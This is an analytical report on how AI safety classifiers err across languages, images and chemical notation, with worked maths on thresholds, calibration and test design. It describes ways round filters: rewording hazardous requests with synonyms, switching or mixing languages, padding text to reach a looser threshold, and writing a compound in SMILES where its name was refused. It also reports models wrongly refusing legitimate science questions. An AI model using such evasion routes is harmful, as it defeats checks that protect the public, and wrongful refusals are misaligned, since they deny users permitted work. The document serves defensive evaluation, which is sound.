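Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page of developer documentation, reports models' scores on Global-MMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages, as percentages of their English scores. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% of its English score in Bengali and Swahili, 98.5% in Yoruba, and between 99.4% and 99.8% in the other eleven languages listed.

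It is tempting to treat such small losses as a limit on extra blocking. Suppose that a tenth of the questions are about biology or medicine, and that the whole loss in Swahili came from classifiers blocking those questions:

extra blocking ≤ loss in score ÷ share of questions = 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = about 8 percentage points

Comparing a model's scores across languages does not reliably show how many questions a classifier blocked, because Anthropic excludes blocked and unanswered questions from each score. In a hypothetical example, a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly in English, with no blocks. It would do equally well in Swahili, but a classifier blocks 17 biology questions, 15 of which the model would have got right. The model then has 885 correct answers out of the remaining 983, which is still 90%. If the blocked questions had counted as wrong answers, the Swahili score would have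 been 88.5%, or 98.3% of the English score.

*EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark that hides its questions in stories, reports that a content filter blocked Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. Yet the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 it answered.

The exclusions do provide a weaker limit, because Anthropic excluded at most 1.7% of the questions for each score. If a tenth of the test is biology or medicine, the classifiers blocked at most 17% of those questions in any listed language. The gap between English and Swahili could therefore be up to 17 points in either direction. If biology and medicine make up 15% of the test, the limit falls to about 11 points.

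That is too loose to rule out a serious gap, but it does imply that Fable 5.2 answered most of the biology questions in all fifteen languages, including Yoruba. If the classifiers had blocked every biology question, as the launch version of Fable 5 did in a small test of school biology, they would have excluded about a tenth of the multilingual test. This assumes that Anthropic left out every blocked question, including any that a fallback model went on to answer, and the page doesn't mention fallback. It also applies only to exam questions, so someone designing a protein in Swahili may have a very different experience.

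### Words with two meanings

Technical vocabulary could cause false positives in one language that would not occur in another. The examples here are constructed, since nobody seems to have measured their effect on a classifier. Spanish "bomba" means both bomb and pump, so a proton pump inhibitor, a common medicine for stomach acid, is called an "inhibidor de la bomba de protones". "Blanco" can mean target, but in a chemistry laboratory it also means a blank, the control sample that contains none of the substance being measured. The Chinese character 核, which means core or nucleus, appears in the words for nuclear weapon (核武器), nucleic acid (核酸) and nuclear magnetic resonance (核磁共振).

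Developers who write their training examples in English can notice ambiguous English words and prepare for them, as HaloGuard's developers did with paired prompts. They are less likely to notice words that become ambiguous in translation. "Bomb" and "pump" both translate to "bomba" in Spanish, but because they are different words in English, a developer has no reason to write a pair of prompts that teaches a classifier to distinguish them. Unless the data happens to include harmless questions about pumps, "bomba" will occur mostly in prompts about explosives, and adding more translations of the same English prompts won't help.

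A classifier that reads Spanish well should interpret "bomba de protones" ("proton pump") correctly, because "de protones" shows that "bomba" means "pump" rather than "bomb". A false positive is more likely with a small classifier, a language it reads poorly or a very short text. An output classifier may also be more prone to this error, because it reaches "bomba" before "de protones", whereas in English "proton" comes first.

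Evidence from English suggests that classifiers rely heavily on vocabulary. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) tested guards on 300 requests to design harmless proteins. Llama Guard 3 flagged 11.3% of them and ShieldGemma, a guard from Google, flagged 9.3%. A small classifier built on a language model pretrained on biomedical text flagged only three, or 1.0%. Those three proteins came from sources that sound more dangerous than the proteins are. One, from tick saliva, is useful in research on blood clotting. The other two, an antimicrobial peptide and a protein that researchers study in connection with inflammation, come from bacteria that cause disease.

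The same guards missed more real hazards when the wording changed. Llama Guard 3 caught 84.5% of requests to design toxins, but on a sample of 50 it caught 52% after a language model replaced the technical terms with near-synonyms, and 8% after the model removed the keywords that signaled the hazard. Translation replaces nearly every word, so a guard that depends on English keywords may miss hazards in a language it handles poorly, and give false positives only where a foreign word resembles a keyword it flags.

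A tester could easily check whether a particular word causes false positives. For example, they could take a Spanish question about a patient on an "inhibidor de la bomba de protones", replace the phrase with "omeprazol", the name of one such drug, and compare the scores. The medical content barely changes, so if the score drops sharply, the word "bomba" probably caused the higher score.

### English terms inside other languages

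Scientific text in other languages is often partly in English. A Thai clinician who advised the HealMed team said that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai translation, so the English forms are more standard and less ambiguous. A long chemical name can be harder to understand in Thai letters because the reader has to work out the English original. A Japanese clinician generally preferred Japanese terms, though English is common for laboratory tests and scans. The team notes that these are the views of a few clinicians, but they describe text that classifiers have to handle. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script where possible, but this doesn't help when the usual form of a word is English.

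A Thai doctor might ask how to treat a farm worker exposed to an organophosphate, a type of pesticide chemically related to nerve agents. The doctor writes the chemical names in English and the rest in Thai. A classifier trained mostly on English will easily recognise the alarming English words, but it may be much worse at processing the Thai, which explains that the question is about treatment. That would produce a boundary false positive. The English terms could also help by making the topic clear. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

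Results for the agent guards offer a hint, since these guards also received a request in one language and everything else in English. The extra changes in their verdicts occurred mainly at steps where the agent's reasoning repeated the user's request in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest that the guards react to the mismatch between the two versions. They looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. If it holds, a Turkish biologist who pastes in an English protocol and asks about it in Turkish could be more likely to get a false positive than one who writes only in English.

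Efforts to stop attackers could increase false positives on mixed-language text. The Frontier Model Forum lists mixing languages in a single prompt among the ways to defeat safety filters, and a developer might respond by training a classifier on mixed-language attacks. Unless the training data also includes ordinary mixed-language text, the classifier could learn to treat the mixture itself as a sign of hazard, as an early version of HaloGuard did with non-Latin script.

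### How to test for a language gap

A valid test needs more than a set of English prompts and a translation program. For Korean chemistry it could go as follows.

1. **Collect originals in both languages.** Korean chemists write or supply Korean texts and English-speaking chemists supply English ones. Professional translators then turn each set into the other language. Patents, safety data sheets and security reports that already exist in both languages are useful additions.

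 The reason for working in both directions is that translated text may itself attract more flags. Let k be the effect of Korean on the false-positive rate and t the effect of being a translation:

 Korean translations − English originals = k + t

 Korean originals − English translations = k − t

The average of the two differences is k. If the first difference is 7 points and the second is 3, Korean adds 5 points and translation adds 2. This calculation assumes that translation has the same effect in both directions.

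2. **Write a hazardous counterpart for each harmless text.** The two should share as much vocabulary as possible and differ in what they ask for. Specialists should write some pairs directly in Korean, so that the test includes ambiguities that don't exist in English.

3. **Have bilingual specialists label the hazards.** At least two should judge each text independently. They should record whether the work is legitimate and also whether the developer's rules forbid it, because dual-use research can be both.

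4. **Send both versions to the same system at about the same time.** The tester should repeat each request, and include reworded versions in the same language and a trivial change such as an extra space. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used controls like these to measure how much a guard's verdicts vary for reasons unrelated to language.

5. **Record each outcome separately.** A classifier block, a model refusal, a fallback answer, an unusable answer and a normal answer are different results. Where possible, the tester should also run the model without its classifiers and the classifiers without the model.

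6. **Report the false-positive rate and the miss rate for each language at a stated threshold.** The report should also give the number of texts. Parallel texts can reduce the number needed, because the tester can count the cases in which the system flagged only one version.

Text originally written in each language is still needed, even when good translations are available. HealMed's experts gave the machine translations an average of more than 4.7 out of 5 for accuracy, fluency and completeness, but their revisions still changed the models' accuracy by an average of 4.9 points in Thai and 5.8 in Zulu, sometimes up and sometimes down. Part of that change is noise, since each dataset had only about 100 questions per language, but it is large enough to hide a moderate language gap or create the appearance of one.

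*Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* used practice questions for the Swiss medical licensing exam, which professional medical translators had translated into German, French and Italian. The 114 text-only questions would make a decent first test of baseline false positives, but they include no hazardous counterparts and cover only languages in which a gap with English seems least likely.

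#### Lessons from the ten-language exercise

*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government AI institutes ran into many of these problems when they tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The paper's account of what went wrong is more useful here than its safety scores, which provide little evidence about false positives in science because the exercise had no category for biology or chemistry and no separate classifier.

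A correctly translated prompt can still have the wrong label. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Waste Land". The Canadian team assessing the Cantonese answers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful there. Hazard labels in biology could also vary by country. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an answer that seems low-risk in one country may give an attacker real help in another with weaker controls on biological materials.

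The exercise also shows why a tester shouldn't rely on a language model to grade the answers. The automated judge's grades differed from those of human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, but on no more than 5% in English. Often the answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning. Because the error rates vary this much between languages, a 10-point gap between Japanese and English could come entirely from the judge's errors.

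A classifier block can be counted the same way in every language if the system reports it with a stop code. Model refusals are harder to count. Vij and colleagues found that refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tend to avoid a direct no, so a search for phrases like "I can't help with that" will miss some of them. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), a study of criminal law, had to add French and German phrases to a standard refusal detector that worked only in English. It took these phrases from answers that models had written in those languages rather than translating the English list.

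Not every unhelpful answer is a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) audited 200 answers in Chinese and Hindi, all from fairly small models, that a judge had labelled as not harmful. Of these, 40.0% were genuine refusals, and another 51.5% avoided the request because of the language or failed to produce a usable answer. A tester who counted all of these as refusals would report more than twice the true number.

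Safety training can make answers less useful without making a model refuse more often. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four models with versions of themselves from which the refusal mechanism had been removed. They used harmless prompts that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages. On two of the three prompt sets, safety training barely changed the refusal rate, yet a judge preferred the unguarded version's answers more often in most of the other languages than in English. The guarded answers tended to be less detailed and less practical. The judge was a language model, which is a weakness given the Japanese results. The method is still worth copying, because comparing the same model with and without its safeguards separates their effect from the model's general weakness in a language.

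#### Who could run it

The hazardous half of the test is hard because it needs people who know both the science and the language, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that they are scarce. Export controls may also limit who can see the prompts, and every outside translator or translation service adds a risk that dangerous details could leak. National AI institutes are better placed to handle these problems than most universities, and some have relevant experience. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that Japan and South Korea translated cybersecurity tests for an earlier stage of the joint exercise. Those tests measured what Mistral Large could do in each language, not how often a classifier blocked legitimate work.

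Few of these restrictions apply to the harmless half. A group of bilingual chemists could collect and publish a few hundred ordinary texts and use them to test any commercial system that shows which blocks came from its classifier. An institute could then run the hazardous counterparts privately on the same systems and publish only the miss rates.

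## Images, structure diagrams and chemical notation

A chemist may ask about a compound by drawing it, and a pathologist may send a photograph of a slide. If the written question is only "What is this used for?", a text classifier has almost nothing to classify. Its errors on such questions depend partly on how it receives the picture.

### Three routes from image to classifier

The simplest way to classify an image is to extract any printed text and pass it to a text classifier. A second way is to have a vision model write a caption and classify that. A third uses a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into a series of numerical vectors. These are placed among the tokens of the question so that a model can process both together. *PGuard* (2026) describes a guard from Alibaba that uses this third method. The guard is a probe that reads the main model's activations after that model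 has combined the image with the text.

Each route loses something different. The entries below follow from how the routes work, not from tests of classifiers.

| Image | Text extraction | Caption | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular structure | Keeps a few atom labels, loses the bonds | May say only "an organic molecule" | May misread a bond or the arrangement in space |
| Plasmid map | Keeps gene names, loses their order | May leave out most of the genes | May blur small labels if the system shrinks the image |
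| Histology slide (stained tissue) | Finds little or no text | May say only "tissue under a microscope" | May miss fine detail in the cells |
| Figure labelled in Korean | Fails if the software reads Korean badly | May mistranslate or skip the labels | May read Korean labels less well than English ones |

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. A plasmid map, the diagram of this ring, usually includes a gene for antibiotic resistance, which lets biologists pick out the cells that took up the plasmid. Text extraction could keep the words "ampicillin resistance" but lose the drawing that shows a routine laboratory tool, and a classifier might then flag the text.

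Molecules pose a different problem for captions, because some structures are hard to express in words. *ChemVTS-Bench* (2025) notes this, and adds that many chemistry questions with pictures test only whether a model can read the text in the pictures. To identify a molecule exactly, a caption would have to give its chemical name or a line of notation. Specialised software can convert a drawing into notation, and *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) found that leading vision models could do better than such software. Both failed on some of the same images, apparently because the molecules were complex.

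A vision encoder can keep the most information, but the model still has to interpret it. *ChemArgus* (2026) concludes from earlier chemistry benchmarks that models lose points by misreading or missing visual details, not through gaps in general knowledge. A misread structure could look more or less dangerous than the real one.

### Everyday images

Wrongful refusals of questions about images were common in 2024. *MOSSBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models on 300 harmless questions about pictures. One picture showed a girl holding a parrot, and the user asked whether it was safe to "put it in a cage". Claude 3 Opus refused 76% of the questions on its website and 31% through its API, while Google's Gemini refused 64% and 35%. Extra filters on the websites might explain the difference, but GPT-4o refused fewer questions on its website (2%) than through its API (8%).

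These models are long out of date, but the study also looked at why they refused. In a sample of 30 refused questions, about 35% of the captions that Claude and Gemini wrote were wrong. One, for example, described a toy gun as a real one. Supplying a correct caption often ended the refusal when a harmless object looked dangerous. It helped much less when the picture was meant to condemn violence or when the model misunderstood what the user wanted, so better vision would have fixed only some of the errors. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) reports that, on another benchmark, correct captions also improved models' judgements of whether a request was safe in the situation shown.

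The classifiers tested in *PGuard* rarely flag ordinary images. Averaged over three general collections of harmless image questions, three versions of the Alibaba guard flagged 0.11%, 0.15% and 0.60%, Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.47%, and LlavaGuard, a guard built for images, flagged 0.99%. These are mostly baseline false positives, since the collections were not chosen for being close to hazardous topics. *PGuard* tests biological, chemical and cyber hazards only with text, so these rates are little evidence of how often the classifiers would flag a harmless picture of a virus or a reaction scheme.

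The developers calibrated separate thresholds for questions with and without images. In the version with the lowest rate, the threshold is 10% for 24 of the 29 hazard categories when the question includes an image, but for only 2 when it is text alone. Using the image thresholds for text would probably flag much more harmless writing.

#### Images in ten languages

In *Lingua-SafetyBench*, Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) measured wrongful refusals by vision models, not classifiers, in several languages. They took two English sets of harmless prompts that can sound dangerous, translated them into ten languages and generated a matching image for each. Across 11 openly available models, the average refusal rate was 1.93% in English and Chinese and 2.82% in the other eight languages, which included Arabic, Japanese and Finnish.

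More than half of that gap comes from one model, Gemma 3, whose rate rose from 2.00% to 5.25%. Without it, the gap shrinks from 0.9 to 0.5 percentage points. Grading errors could also explain a gap this small. GPT-5 was the main judge, and in a check of 3,840 answers, its grades differed from human reviewers' grades on about 4% of the English answers and 9% of the Finnish ones.

The main part of the benchmark consists of 100,440 harmful image-text pairs. When the hazard was in the text, models produced harmful answers more often in the other eight languages (47.9%) than in English and Chinese (44.1%). When it was in the image, they did so less often in the other eight (31.7%) than in English and Chinese (34.4%). Shi and colleagues suggest that models read images less well in the other languages. In one example, a model understood the English version of an image about malware but misread the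 Arabic version and gave a harmless answer that missed the point. The same weakness could affect honest users, because a model that can't read the Arabic labels on a figure may miss the words that show the work is legitimate.

*PGuard* also reports classifiers' F1 scores on Lingua-SafetyBench. If the test used only the harmful pairs, no flag could be wrong, and the share of hazards caught follows directly from the score:

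recall = F1 ÷ (2 − F1)

The best version of the guard on its 9-billion-parameter base model scored 0.788, which means it missed 35% of the hazards. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.509 and missed 66%. The test has no harmless pairs, so it can't be used to measure a false-positive rate in any language. Llama Guard 4 again combines few false positives with many misses.

### Medical images

The closest evidence on scientific images comes from Okonkwo and colleagues, who also tested Claude Fable 5 on 1,000 medical questions with images while its launch classifier was still in place.

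| Benchmark | Images | Questions | Fable 5 refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathVQA | Pathology, mainly tissue slides | 171 | 71 (41.5%) |
| MedXpertQA MM | Specialist clinical images | 400 | 32 (8.0%) |
| VQA-RAD | Radiology | 179 | 0 |
| SLAKE | Radiology | 250 | 0 |

The paper gives no refusal rates for the two radiology sets, but the other six benchmarks account for all 1,945 of Fable 5's refusals.

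The difference between 41.5% and zero is too large to be due to chance, but the study doesn't show whether the images or the text triggered the blocks. In MedXpertQA MM, the subject of the question seems to have mattered most. The published percentages imply that Fable 5 refused 20 of 70 basic-science questions (29%) and 12 of the other 330 (4%), almost the same split as on the text-only licensing exam. Many of the refused image questions described a patient but asked about a mechanism.

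That explanation doesn't fit PathVQA, where Fable 5 refused purely descriptive questions as well as questions about disease, and Okonkwo and colleagues found no pattern in the content. The classifier may have treated stained tissue as biology, nearly all of which it blocked at launch, and X-rays as medicine. Alternatively, an output classifier may have reacted to the answers, since descriptions of diseased tissue contain more biological vocabulary than descriptions of scans. A tester could distinguish between these explanations by sending each refused question without its image, and each image with a neutral request such as naming its main colours.

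Claude Opus 4.8 showed the opposite pattern, refusing 7% of SLAKE questions but none from PathVQA, so not every Anthropic model refuses questions about pathology images.

All the questions were in English. The team filtered out SLAKE's Chinese questions, which could serve as an easy first test of whether false positive rates on images differ by language.

Some apparent refusals of scientific images may have nothing to do with safety. In the 2024 test of chemistry and materials questions, GPT-4o refused 50% of those about laboratory safety and 37.2% of those about images from atomic force microscopes, which map surfaces with a fine tip. It also refused 49.5% of questions about the symmetry of crystal structures but only 0.5% of those about their density. Another model refused 30% of the density questions and none of the symmetry ones. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models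 for chemistry and materials research* attributes GPT-4o's refusals mainly to safety training. That is plausible for the laboratory safety questions, but asking about a crystal's symmetry is no more dangerous than asking about its density. The model may have declined questions it couldn't answer.

### One molecule, several notations

Chemists can also write a molecule as a line of text. The most common system is SMILES (Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System). Methyl butanoate, a simple ester, is CCCC(=O)OC. Each letter is an atom, "=" marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and the reader infers the hydrogen atoms. Starting from the other end gives COC(=O)CCC, a different string for the same molecule.

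A model may refuse a question about a compound in one notation and answer the same question in another. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) asked models about the smell of molecules, putting each question once with the compound's name and once with its SMILES string. When asked whether one hazardous compound has an odour, Claude Opus 4.6 refused the version with the name but answered the SMILES version correctly. For another hazardous compound, it refused both versions. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and the models from other companies refused no questions about either compound.

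Makri and colleagues attribute the refusals to a safety filter that reacts to the compound's name. They argue that the questions were legitimate because knowing whether a toxic substance has a smell matters for protective equipment and judging exposure. But this happened with only a handful of the 175 compounds, and it is unclear whether a classifier or the model itself refused.

*onepot-Bench 0* (2026) finds a similar effect on a larger scale. It compares SMILES, common names and registry numbers. For some classes of controlled substance, changing the notation shifted the average refusal rate across models by about 7 to 15 percentage points. The notation that produced the most refusals varied by class. Most of these refusals were presumably correct, but if notation affects how a system handles controlled compounds, it probably also affects how the system handles permitted ones.

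Chemical notation could raise or lower the rate of false positives. A classifier that flags a compound's alarming name may not recognise the same compound in SMILES, much as the guards in the hate-speech test failed to recognise hostility in romanised Hindi. But Anthropic's 2025 input classifier had instructions to flag text too obscure to understand, and it might mistake a long string of symbols for a hidden message. In that case, a harmless molecule could be less likely to be flagged if the text used its name.

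Models understand chemical names better than SMILES strings. Across all the smell questions, the 21 model configurations that Makri and colleagues tested scored about 7 points higher on average with names than with SMILES. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) offers a direct check of whether a model can connect the two. It gives the model a SMILES string with either the right name or the name of a similar molecule and asks whether they match. A classifier built on a model that fails this check might confuse a medicine with a similar but hazardous molecule.

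### Structure diagrams remain untested

No published study seems to have tested a safety classifier on structure diagrams. Studies that use such images usually measure models' skill. *Can Language Models Build Molecules in Three Dimensions?* (2026), for example, gives nine models a picture of a molecule and asks them to produce its three-dimensional structure. *SafeMol* (2026) comes closer, because it measures wrongful refusals by molecular models with text alone and with a molecular graph added. But a molecular graph is a data structure that lists atoms and bonds, not a drawing, and the refusals come from the models themselves, not from a separate classifier.

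A test could ask the same harmless question about a compound in four ways, identifying it by name, SMILES string, registry number or drawing. Running the test in both Korean and English would also help explain any difference in false-positive rates between the languages, because SMILES strings and registry numbers are identical in both and most structure diagrams are nearly so, while names often differ. Suppose a classifier's false-positive rate is 6 percentage points higher in Korean than in English when the question names the compound, but only 2 points higher when it uses SMILES. The 2 points would come from how the classifier handles the rest of the Korean question, and the other 4 from the Korean names.

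## Thresholds, calibration and retraining

If a classifier flags more legitimate text in Korean than in English, the easiest remedy is to set a different threshold for Korean. Whether that works depends on how Korean affects the scores of both hazardous and legitimate texts.

### A shift in scores and a loss of separation

Suppose that legitimate English texts get scores that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that hazardous English texts average 4 with the same spread. For any threshold:

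false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(threshold − mean of legitimate scores)

miss rate = Φ(threshold − mean of hazardous scores)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of the legitimate English texts and misses about 5% of the hazardous ones.

In another language, legitimate texts have an average score of 1. The same threshold flags 9.2% of them, and raising it to 3.33 brings the false positive rate back to 1%. How many hazardous texts the higher threshold misses depends on their scores in that language.

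| Language | Mean hazardous score | Threshold | Legitimate texts flagged | Hazardous texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4 | 2.33 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Other | 5 | 2.33 | 9.2% | 0.4% |
| Other | 5 | 3.33 | 1.0% | 4.7% |
| Other | 4 | 2.33 | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Other | 4 | 3.33 | 1.0% | 25.1% |

If the hazardous texts average 5, all scores in the language have shifted up by 1, and the higher threshold fully corrects for the shift. If they average 4, the scores of hazardous and harmless texts are closer together than in English, and no threshold can match both the false positive rate and the false negative rate in English.

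A loss of separation can be easy to overlook. In this example, a hazardous text scores higher than a legitimate one 99.8% of the time in English and 98.3% of the time in the language with lost separation. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the classifier misses five times as many hazardous texts in that language as in English.

A separate Hindi threshold that lowered the smaller HaloGuard version's false-positive rate in Hindi from 68.5% to the English rate of 22.1% would raise its Hindi miss rate from 5.8% to about 37%. This rough estimate uses the figures in *HaloGuard 1.0* and assumes that scores for harmful and harmless text are normally distributed with equal spread.

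*Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that mark text as written by AI. In one test, a single threshold for eleven languages caught none of the marked text, although marked text outscored unmarked text 98.6% of the time. A separate threshold for each language caught 79.9% on average. But the same kind of watermark was harder to detect when an instruction-tuned version of the model answered prompts by native speakers. The shared threshold then caught 3.7% of marked text, and separate thresholds caught only 15.1%.

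Nemecek and colleagues attribute near-zero detection to the threshold if marked text still scores higher than unmarked text much more than half the time. In the second test, marked text scored higher 85.1% of the time, but new thresholds recovered little of the lost detection. Resetting the threshold and measuring the misses directly is safer than relying on this comparison.

Changes in both error rates can also help distinguish a shift in scores from a weaker ability to separate safe steps from attacks. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated users' requests to AI agents into Amharic, the guard Nemotron 3.5 blocked 5.0 percentage points more of the safe steps and caught 1.7 points more of the attacks, as would happen if its scores shifted upward. With German requests, TS-Guard blocked 3.6 points more of the safe steps but caught 2.6 points fewer of the attacks. This suggests that it separated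 the two less well, although the drop in detection could be due to chance.

A smaller guard, Nemotron Nano 9B, blocked fewer safe steps in Amharic and also caught fewer attacks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger conclude that small guards like this one can no longer tell attacks from safe steps, but a downward shift in scores could produce the same pattern. They also tried blocking a step only at the maximum score. Verdicts then changed with language even more often in the guards that were already sensitive to it, so raising a single threshold for all languages is not a reliable fix.

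### Setting a threshold for each language

To set a threshold for Korean, a developer scores a sample of legitimate Korean texts and chooses the score that only the desired share of them reach. For a 1% false-positive rate, this is the 99th percentile. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* also sets thresholds separately by input language and translation method.

Calculating a threshold is simple but requires a lot of data. Nemecek and colleagues required at least 200 unmarked texts to set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. With only 200 texts, the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores. If it is set at the second-highest score, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.8%. With 3,000 texts and the threshold at the 30th-highest score, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.4%.

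The developer then needs fresh texts to check the result. If the true false-positive rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no false positives in 3,000 independent texts would be:

(1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.05

If a classifier flags none of 3,000 harmless texts, the result supports a false positive rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In general, supporting a rate below p takes about 3 ÷ p texts with no false positives. If the classifier flags one text, supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 4,700. Testing for that rate separately in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, in ten languages, would take at least 90,000 texts. HealMed, a nine-language medical benchmark, has 1,000 questions per language, enough to support a rate below 0.3% in a language if a classifier flagged none of them.

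A developer could sample its own traffic instead, since nearly all of it is legitimate. But any hazardous texts in the sample would probably have the highest scores and push the threshold up. The developer also needs some known hazardous texts to check whether the classifier still separates them from legitimate ones. About 100 would be enough to distinguish a 25% miss rate from a 5% one.

#### Misidentified and mixed languages

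A system whose thresholds vary by language must first identify the language of each text. This is difficult for very short questions, Hindi in Latin letters and text that is mostly formulas. In the worked example, a legitimate text in another language has a 9.2% chance of being flagged if the system mistakes it for English. If the system made this mistake with 5% of the legitimate texts in that language, their overall false-positive rate would be 1.4% instead of 1%.

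Text that mixes languages has no obvious threshold. A Thai doctor's question with English chemical names resembles neither the Thai sample nor the English one, and the English words may raise its score. Treating Thai mixed with English as its own category would require a few thousand more texts.

Different thresholds for different languages could also give attackers a reason to switch languages. If the scores have only shifted, translating a hazardous request doesn't help an attacker, because the request's score rises along with the threshold. If the classifier separates hazardous from benign text less well in the other language, translation raises the chance of getting through from 5% to 25%. An attacker might also pad an English request with enough foreign text to trigger the higher threshold. If the padding didn't change the score, the classifier would miss 25% of such requests.

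The developer could block this trick by using the lower threshold whenever the language is uncertain, but honest people who mix languages would then get more false positives. A less harmful option is to send texts that score between the two thresholds to a second classifier, as a two-stage system does. In the example, 8.2% of legitimate texts in the other language would get a second check.

### Temperature scaling and calibration error

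Temperature scaling makes a classifier's scores more or less extreme so that they better match how often it is right. It converts a score p to log-odds, divides by a number T called the temperature, and converts the result back to a probability:

new score = σ(log(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ T), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

With T = 5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.71 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.61. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.5 the verdict never changes. At other thresholds some verdicts can change, but the texts keep the same order, so moving the threshold would have the same effect.

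Using one temperature for all languages cannot improve the trade-off between false positives and misses. A separate temperature for each language cannot correct a shift in a language's scores, because it moves scores toward or away from 0.5 but never across it. Correcting a shift requires adding a constant to the log-odds in each language, which is equivalent to changing that language's threshold.

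The usual measure of whether scores are reliable is expected calibration error. A tester sorts texts into bins by the classifier's confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of texts in bin × |share correct − average confidence|)

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) measured this error for six guard models on BeaverTails, a collection of chatbot answers with safety labels. It tested temperature scaling alone and combined with robustness training, which trains a guard to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same answer. The table shows the calibration error in percentage points.

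| Guard | Original | With temperature scaling | With robustness training and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 28.7 | 18.1 | 12.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 25.6 | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Granite Guardian (2B) | 4.7 | 5.6 | 7.3 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 8.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 |
| ShieldGemma (2B) | 48.4 | 32.2 | 22.0 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 48.4 | 38.5 | 23.7 |

Temperature scaling improved calibration most for the worst-calibrated guard models, but their accuracy stayed the same. The smaller ShieldGemma was right 47.8% of the time both before and after scaling.

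Training a guard to score paraphrases of a text consistently can change which texts it flags, and this might work across languages if translations replaced the paraphrases. Consistency alone is a poor goal, however. When Pinneri and Louizos trained guards toward the average score of each set of paraphrases, verdicts became more consistent partly because the guards rated more text as safe, and accuracy fell. Their preferred method uses a more cautious target score and raised accuracy by about 2.5% on average.

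They report that the improvement carries over to styles absent from training, such as legalese and pirate talk. However, three of the six guards flagged more answers after training when answers they had confidently rated safe were reworded in these styles. Many of these flags would be false positives, and a translation may differ from its original more than a change of style does.

A later guard, LLaDA-Guard, produces its scores differently, by comparing how probable the text would be if it were safe with how probable it would be if it were unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLaDA-Guard's calibration error averages 8.75 points across seven benchmarks, the lowest of 13 guards, compared with 9.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard.

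Good average calibration doesn't guarantee the fewest false positives. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12.1% of harmless prompts that sound unsafe, compared with 19.8% for Qwen3Guard and 5.2% for Llama Guard 3. Calibration also varies between benchmarks. Qwen3Guard's calibration error was 3.2 points on one and 26.9 on another, so good calibration on English text is weak evidence of good calibration on Korean chemistry text.

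Neither paper gives calibration errors by language, and pooling languages can hide poor calibration. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.8 to equal numbers of English and Turkish texts, and 90% of the English texts and 70% of the Turkish texts are hazardous. Overall, 80% of these texts are hazardous, so the pooled calibration error for them is zero, even though the scores are off by 10 percentage points in each language.

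Calibration also depends on how common hazardous text is. If a classifier is well calibrated on a test set where half the texts are hazardous, 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 will be hazardous. If only 1% of real traffic is hazardous and the classifier otherwise behaves the same, about 4% of texts with that score will be. The share of hazardous text could also differ between languages, so a developer would need to know it for each language to interpret the scores as probabilities.

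### Translating into English before classifying

Another option is to translate every text into English and use an English classifier. *Translate, then Detect* compares this with classifying the original text, using toxic and harmless comments in 17 languages. When no available classifier had been trained on the same kind of data, the best pipeline with translation separated toxic from harmless comments better than classifying the original text did in 13 of 16 languages. Compared with classifiers trained on matching data, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

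Translation's 13 wins somewhat overstate its advantage. Each win compares the best translation result on the test data with the best direct result, and there were many more combinations of translators and English classifiers to choose from than direct classifiers. When the same multilingual classifier scored both the originals and the translations, translation did better in 12 of 16 languages.

Translating text before classifying it had a greater benefit over classifying the original directly for languages with more online text and better translation, so translation could widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. But in six of the seven languages with the least data, translating and then using a conventional classifier was more accurate than asking the language model Llama 3.1 8B to judge the original text.

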